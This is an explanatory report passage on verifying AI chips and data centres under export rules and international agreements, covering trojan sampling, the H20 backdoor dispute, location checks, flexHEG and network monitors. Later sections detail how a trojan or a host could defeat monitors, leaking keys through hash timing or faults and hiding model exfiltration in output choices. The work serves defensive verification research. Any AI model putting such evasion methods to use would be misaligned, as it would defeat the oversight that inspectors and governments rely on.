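The last column of the table uses d = 70%, roughly the share of changes that Puschner's team first found on its 28 nm chip.

| Altered chips in a fleet of 100,000 | Inspections for 95% confidence, perfect method | Inspections for 95% confidence, 70% method |
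|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | about 430 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 37,000 |
| 2 | 77,600 | impossible (91% at most) |
| 1 | 95,000 | impossible (70% at most) |

Inspecting a chip again helps only if the method can show that kind of change but missed it by bad luck, for example because of a speck of dust. For altered doping in an X-ray image of the wiring, d is practically zero, so the verifier could inspect every chip without finding the change.

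False positives also add up as more chips are tested. If a method wrongly flags one in every 1,000 good chips, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing 95,000 chips would produce about 95 false alarms and find at most one real case.

At the speed of the 28 nm trial, imaging 300 dies of 800 mm² with one electron microscope would take about 1,000 years and destroy all of them. Huang's infrared machine could scan the same number in 50 to 300 days, but on chips made with a current process it would miss anything smaller than a large added block.

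The verifier also has to draw the sample at random from a complete list of the chips, and at short notice. The formula doesn't apply if the owner chooses the chips or has a week to swap them. An attacker might also alter only the few machines that handle passwords or keys, so a verifier who worries about those should inspect them separately instead of relying on a sample of the whole fleet.

When a factory has altered every chip, f is 1 and the inspector needs to sample only one. Detection then depends only on whether the inspector can recognise the change, as in the dispute over Nvidia's H20.

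### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and claimed that US experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It presented no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors for remote access or control, and its security chief argued a few days later that building one in would be a gift to hackers.

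Chinese companies already had large numbers of H20s, so Chinese laboratories had enough samples. But the chip has about 800 mm² of circuitry made on one of TSMC's 4 nm-class processes, and only Nvidia and its suppliers have the layout, so an outside laboratory would have nothing to compare its images with. A remote shutdown feature might also exist only in firmware. Nvidia can't disprove the allegation with images either, unless it also publishes the design.

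As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a physical inspection of the H20, so neither the allegation nor Nvidia's denial has been verified. Trade has partly moved on to other chips. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Washington now allows the more powerful H200 into China case by case.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

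The lawmakers' proposal that worried the Chinese regulator was the Chip Security Act. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would have made chip makers include a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who sponsors the bill, told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already had much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which is close to what the Chinese regulator feared.

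A location check combines a key with a clock. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be at most

distance = 300 km × t / 2

away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel a third slower, so the real distance is usually shorter still.

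The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. A slow reply is therefore inconclusive, but a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has copied its key to a computer in Singapore and shipped the chip to Shenzhen. This is why Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security problem. If a smuggled chip never goes online, it doesn't reply, and the verifier learns that it is missing but not where it is.

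A location check therefore helps with counting chips and recognising known units. It does nothing to establish whether their circuits are unmodified.

The bill's requirements loosened as it moved through Congress. The Senate text (US Congress, 2025) would have required location checks within 180 days. A House committee approved a revised version 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that this version allowed a year. Rehman's stronger objection is that it mentions "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. The sampling argument supports this objection, because an owner with advance notice can reduce the altered fraction on site to zero.

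In June, Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lets the Commerce Department choose among site audits, signed statements from trusted companies, and location checks that use a trusted server. The department may keep a registry of each exported chip's location and user, but doesn't have to. Rehman thinks the registry should be compulsory, because its records could later help to verify a treaty. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to the chip. This makes it cheaper to adopt, but the checks may have to depend on whatever protection existing chips give their keys.

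The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could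 indicate which country the chips are in.

So Nvidia could probably build a basic location check, but a prototype doesn't establish whether the check would withstand a government trying to extract the keys.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, and that the House could vote on it that week. The bill includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. A former White House official said it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Beijing had already denounced the plan to add the chip measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced processor would need a valid licence before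 it could connect.

### Smuggling, and trackers in the shipments

The case for location checks depends on how much smuggling there is. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) presents the two statements together. Nobody now seriously disputes that smuggling happens, but its scale is uncertain. The largest public allegation is the $2.5 billion diversion case.

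Location trackers are a simpler method than signed replies. News reports in August 2025 said that US authorities had secretly put them in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. Some trackers were reportedly in the packaging and others inside the servers. How many shipments had them, and whether the practice continues, is not public.

A tracker doesn't need the chip maker's help, and it works while the server is switched off. But it only reports its own position. Resellers reportedly search for trackers, and anyone who finds one can leave it in a warehouse in Malaysia and send the server on. A tracker that a government hides inside a server is also an undeclared device, so a buyer who X-rays new servers for spy chips might well find it.

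## Whether rival states could trust each other's chips

A government that wants to check a rival's data centre would probably have to install equipment there, and the rival would have good reason to suspect that equipment. Arms-control researchers have worked on the same problem with nuclear warheads since the late 1980s.

### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

When a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, the other side wants to know that the warhead is real. The plutonium or uranium inside gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can measure. But a detailed measurement would also reveal how the weapon works. Engineers therefore proposed an information barrier, a device that analyses the radiation and displays only pass or fail.

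When inspectors verify a nuclear warhead, both sides have to trust the device that measures its radiation. The host needs to be sure that the device can't leak the measurement, and the inspector that it has no hidden switch that would let the host pass off a fake. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that almost thirty years of work had produced no system that satisfied both. The host would object to an inspector taking the device apart after using it, because by then it has handled secret data. Checking it beforehand was difficult because the electronics were complex. One US system used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Several prototypes also relied on commercial parts whose makers kept the designs secret.

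Kütt and Glaser used the MOS 6502, a processor that nobody had any reason to sabotage when it was new. It dates from the 1970s, ran many early home computers, and has 4,237 transistors made on an 8 µm process. Hobbyists have worked out its whole circuit from photographs of the die, and one project rebuilt it from separate transistors. Nobody in 1980 could have known what software a warhead inspector would run forty years later, so a useful backdoor from that time is very unlikely. A slow processor with little memory also leaves little room to hide malicious software.

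The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit cards:

1. A gamma ray makes a flash in a crystal of sodium iodide, and a light sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse. The height of the pulse indicates the gamma ray's energy.
2. One of the cards assigns each pulse to one of 256 energy levels.
3. The computer counts 262,144 pulses, which takes a little over two minutes at 2,000 a second.
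4. It merges the 256 levels into 12 bins and compares them with a template. The template comes from an earlier measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one that the inspector picked at random from a missile.

The comparison uses a standard statistical test:

χ² = Σ (M<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>)² / T<sub>i</sub>

M<sub>i</sub> is the number of pulses in bin i, and T<sub>i</sub> is the number in the template. When the two objects are identical, random variation adds about 1 per bin, for a total of roughly 12. If a bin that should contain 20,000 pulses contains 21,000, that bin alone adds 50.

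Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt to represent a genuine warhead, and the same cobalt plus a weak caesium source to represent a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate, with the threshold set at 100. The program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for an expert to check line by line.

This shows that a very simple computer can do the job, but the team tested it only on laboratory sources. The team also appears to have tested the same 150 measurements of the genuine object that it averaged to make the template, which makes a match slightly easier. Real warheads of one type differ in age and manufacture, so the two countries would have to negotiate the threshold.

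The argument from age also applies to only some of the parts. The new cards include a ready-made high-voltage supply and a chip that digitises the pulses, and either could contain something hidden. Someone could also put a modern chip in a 6502's package. A die the size of the 6502's, about 17 mm², would have room for some 25 million standard cells at the density of the 28 nm chip in Puschner's trial.

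Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the processor's age or comparing it with the known design under an X-ray microscope. An ordinary X-ray machine would show little of the original wiring, because the wiring is aluminium, which absorbs X-rays almost as strongly as silicon does. Ptychography could distinguish the two. Scanning the whole die would take about eight months at the speed of the 2019 overview scan, but that scan had a much finer resolution than 8 µm features require.

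A 6502 would be far too slow to monitor a data centre. A single 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, while a 6502 running at 1 MHz executes at most half a million instructions a second. Any monitor would need a much more capable chip, which would also be harder to inspect.

### The case against checking finished chips

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that even a well-resourced state probably can't verify an advanced chip after someone else has made it. According to the report, no known non-destructive technique can image tens of billions of transistors "spread across dozens of layers". Destructive methods ruin the chips they examine, and no known method can prove that the remaining chips are identical to the destroyed ones.

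The claim about imaging is correct for any inspection that a state could carry out on chips it wants to use, though it is too strong if taken literally. The Swiss team's 2024 X-ray scan showed individual transistors, but only in a tiny fragment of a processor. Scanning a large die that way would take about 280,000 years, probably ruin it and still miss altered doping.

The claim about identical chips also holds for small trojans, because process variation hides differences of a few gates.

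Harack and colleagues accept that random inspections could work when cheating requires altering many chips. They worry more about a case in which one altered device gives an outsider access to a whole pod, a group of closely connected AI chips, and all the unencrypted data inside it. Inspecting a sample of the chips would probably miss that device.

Harack and colleagues think simpler chips can be verified, and ask for research into how complex a verifiable chip can be. Huang's infrared images suggest part of an answer, since they show single gates at 130 nm but only larger additions at 22 nm. Harack and colleagues expect chips simple enough to inspect to be slower than the best ones.

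Alternatively, both sides could watch the chip being made. Observers would have to confirm that the masks match an agreed layout, follow the wafers through hundreds of steps to make sure nobody changes the doping, and see the right dies go into the right packages. Harack and colleagues expect TSMC, NVIDIA and their governments to resist, because observers could learn the secrets that keep these companies ahead.

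*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews ways to protect chip production and finds that none is sufficient alone. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and having neutral bodies carry them out. Companies might be more willing to cooperate with neutral inspectors, but both governments would have to trust those inspectors with the companies' secrets.

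### An open processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would move the checking to a separate chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that reveals tampering, and monitors the data going in and out. Depending on the version, it can report what the AI chip did or stop it from doing work that breaks the rules. The parties can update the rules later. The AI chip needs no special security features, so Harack and colleagues think flexHEG could also work with older or untrusted hardware.

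Both sides are supposed to trust the guarantee processor because its design is public. Anyone can check the design for trojans, but that doesn't establish that the foundry made the chip as designed. A foundry employee could still change the doping or swap two standard cells that look the same.

The proposal therefore depends on a trustworthy foundry, joint supervision of production, or a chip that both sides can check afterwards. Chips made with an older manufacturing process would be easier to check, and a small control chip could probably be made that way. A processor that has to inspect or encrypt all of an AI chip's traffic is more likely to need a newer process.

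The enclosure doesn't protect against a trojan that was in the chip before the factory sealed it in, and makes the chip harder to examine later. Inspectors would have to check the chip before sealing, then make sure nobody replaces it on the way to the data centre.

### Combining several independent checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the assumption that any one method may fail. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

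- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps, which copy data passing between machines
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by each country

They have the least confidence in security features built into the AI chips. Researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken such protections, and a flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices are cheaper to replace, and their makers can put security ahead of speed.

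The two sides would agree on a simple, public design for the taps. The host would scan the devices, take apart a random sample, oversee production and limit how much data each device can send. The verifying country would rely on suppliers it trusts and on enclosures that show tampering.

Baker and colleagues suggest taking chips apart faster by opening as many copies as a chip has layers and imaging a different layer of each. They also suggest using many electron beams at once, and note that some mask-making machines have 260,000. At the pace of Puschner's trial, one microscope would need 3.4 years to image a single layer of an 800 mm² die. A hundred beams, roughly what commercial multi-beam microscopes have, would cut this to about 12 days. With 260,000 beams it would take about seven minutes, but a microscope would have to collect a separate signal from every beam, which mask-making machines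 don't do because they only draw patterns.

Scanning only the critical part of a chip is more realistic. Scanning a 1 mm² security circuit would take about a day and a half. But Baker and colleagues warn that such a circuit could be a decoy that does little in the real chip, so the inspector also has to check how it connects to the rest.

The value of six layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each independently has a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they have a 98% chance. If one trojan disables the three technical layers because they all use the same chip, the chance falls to 88%. The remaining three layers depend on people, and Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because a government may be able to keep a small group of loyal staff quiet. Baker and colleagues also expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until there is substantial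 further research.

### Giving each side its own processor

In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya gives up on finding a chip that both sides can trust and classes every processor as untrusted unless the country relying on it made it domestically. Inspecting a processor doesn't change its status, partly because some trojans alter only the doping. Cankaya was more hopeful in an earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which suggested that a tap's logic could be simple enough to inspect physically.

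In the new design, each country processes the data with its own chips and checks the other's results. Both countries need to inspect only the parts that contain no processor, such as optical splitters. A common type of splitter consists of two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can examine the joint under a microscope, and an ordinary X-ray scan should show whether the housing contains a chip. Either side could also take a splitter at short notice for destructive testing in a laboratory.

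Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a network monitor based on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The monitor sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The host keeps a copy of the data that passes through, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
2. A processor that the verifying country trusts calculates a hash of each block of data. A hash is a short number that anyone can recalculate from the data, but that doesn't reveal the data. It is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash.
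3. The hashes leave on a separate fibre, where a splitter gives the host a copy. The host recalculates them to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
4. The host's own equipment receives the hashes and sends them out again on a fixed schedule, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifying country's processor check that the host didn't change them.
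5. Later, the verifying country picks some of the hashes, and the host has to produce the matching data in a secure room. Computers there repeat the AI calculations to see whether they match what the host declared.

In the working paper, this last step uses at least three separate computers, supplied by the host, the verifying country and a third party. The computers release a result only if their outputs match.

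Network traffic also contains numbers that must be unpredictable for security, such as the starting sequence number of a new connection. The host could hide messages in these numbers, so the monitor replaces them. To keep either side from controlling the replacements, each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it, which fixes the choice without revealing it. Both devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit with XOR. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers was.

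Cankaya also assumes that a cheating state wants to avoid getting caught. It therefore has to hide every violation, because a single discovery would expose it. If each violation has a 10% chance of discovery, a state that commits 22 has a 90% chance of being caught at least once.

### One network monitor, four approaches

Suppose country A wants to monitor a data centre in country B. The monitor sits on a 100-gigabit link and sends A one hash for every megabyte of traffic. B is afraid that a trojan in the monitor could leak its secrets to A. A is afraid that a trojan could help B hide forbidden work. The approaches differ in how they deal with these two possibilities:

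| Approach | What inspectors examine | What the countries have to trust | What one hidden trojan could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | The monitor's chips or their production, and the building and its cables | The shared monitor, or several separately designed ones that check each other | With a shared monitor, leak data to A or hide traffic for B. With several, cause a mismatch |
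| flexHEG | The public design, the finished processor and its enclosure | The foundry, or the method of checking its chips | Approve forbidden work, leak data, or block work that the rules allow |
| Baker and colleagues | Every tap from outside, and a random sample from inside | That the sample represents the rest, and that the layers fail separately | Defeat the network taps, leaving the other layers |
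| Cankaya | Splitters, one-way links, cables and the building | Each country's own chips, and the guards | Leak a little data to A, or hide traffic for B if the trojan is in A's own chip |

The simplest way for A to leak data would be to send some hashes slightly early and others slightly late. The hashes would still be correct, so B could not detect the leak by recalculating them. The link carries 12,500 hashes a second, so at one bit per hash, a trojan could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a fiftieth of a second. Leaking a one-terabyte AI model would take 20 years, so B has much more reason to worry about its keys than its models. This threat applies to any shared monitor unless B controls the timing of its output.

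Cankaya's design blocks this leak because B's equipment resends the hashes on a fixed schedule. The trojan could still leak information by deliberately miscalculating a hash. Cankaya counts a deliberate fault in the secure room as leaking one bit, but a fault on the hash link can leak more because the choice of which hash to get wrong also carries information. The link carries about a billion hashes a day, so one fault could convey up to 30 bits, and nine could reveal an encryption key. The two countries would have to agree on a very low limit for faults.

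A trojan that works for B is harder to stop. The monitor sees all of B's traffic, so B could trigger the trojan by sending a secret number through the link. For the next 80 seconds, while B moves a terabyte model out of the data centre, the monitor could send hashes of harmless data that B has prepared. If A later asked to see the data, B could produce the harmless data, which would match the hashes.

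The splitters don't protect A here, because the host is supposed to recalculate the hashes and the host is cheating. A has to be sure that its own processor is sound. Cankaya's requirement that A make this processor domestically helps, but domestically made chips can still contain purchased circuit blocks, and someone at the foundry could work for B. Many countries also have no foundry that could make a suitable chip.

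Duplicate processors are a better protection, and they don't require anyone to find a trojan in a chip. The working paper recommends that A calculate every hash on several simple devices from different suppliers, so that B would have to plant a matching trojan in all of them. In case the two sides can't agree to trust any single device, Harack and colleagues raise the similar possibility of having two or three separately designed monitors produce the same hashes.

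The flexHEG version could do the most damage if it failed, because some flexHEG designs can stop the AI chips from working. A trojan in the guarantee processor might let A shut down B's data centre. The Chinese regulator raised the same fear about Nvidia's H20. The risk is greater if every guarantee processor is made with the same set of masks, since a change to the masks would affect all of them.

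Under Baker and colleagues' plan, inspecting a random sample of taps would probably miss a single altered one among thousands. B's limits on what the tap can send would reduce the damage from a leak, but A would have to rely on the plan's other layers to detect hidden traffic.

### What remains after removing the trusted chip

Duplicate processors work only if all the data goes through the monitor. A hidden radio, or a signal sent through the power cables, would bypass it. Cankaya therefore relies on guards, sensors, jamming and random inspections, and considers it much more realistic to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending a terabyte out of the building would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than 20 seconds, so B could still get useful answers from a model it wasn't supposed to run.

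B could leak much more data without a trojan or hidden radio. Repeating an AI calculation can give slightly different results, because the computer may add the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The check in the secure room has to tolerate these differences, so B could encode a message by choosing among the acceptable outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or word fragment. A data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

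That is the worst case, in which every processor is fully occupied and B controls all the outputs. If B has to record how it ran each calculation, the computers in the secure room may be able to repeat it exactly, which would close most of this gap. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition on a small model, but not yet at a practical speed. Nobody has built and tested the complete monitor. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months, which would cost little compared with imaging even one advanced chip.

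The countries would also have to agree on what to do when two processors produce different hashes. The cause could be a trojan, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped one bit. If untampered equipment made one mistake in every trillion hashes, a single link would produce a mismatch about every two and a half years, and a data centre with a hundred links would have one every nine days. Cankaya warns in the working paper that an agreement would soon collapse if the countries treated every mismatch as cheating, but that ignoring mismatches would let a country pass off cheating as technical faults. Cankaya calls for an agreed procedure that reveals more data step by step until the cause is clear, but leaves the details open.
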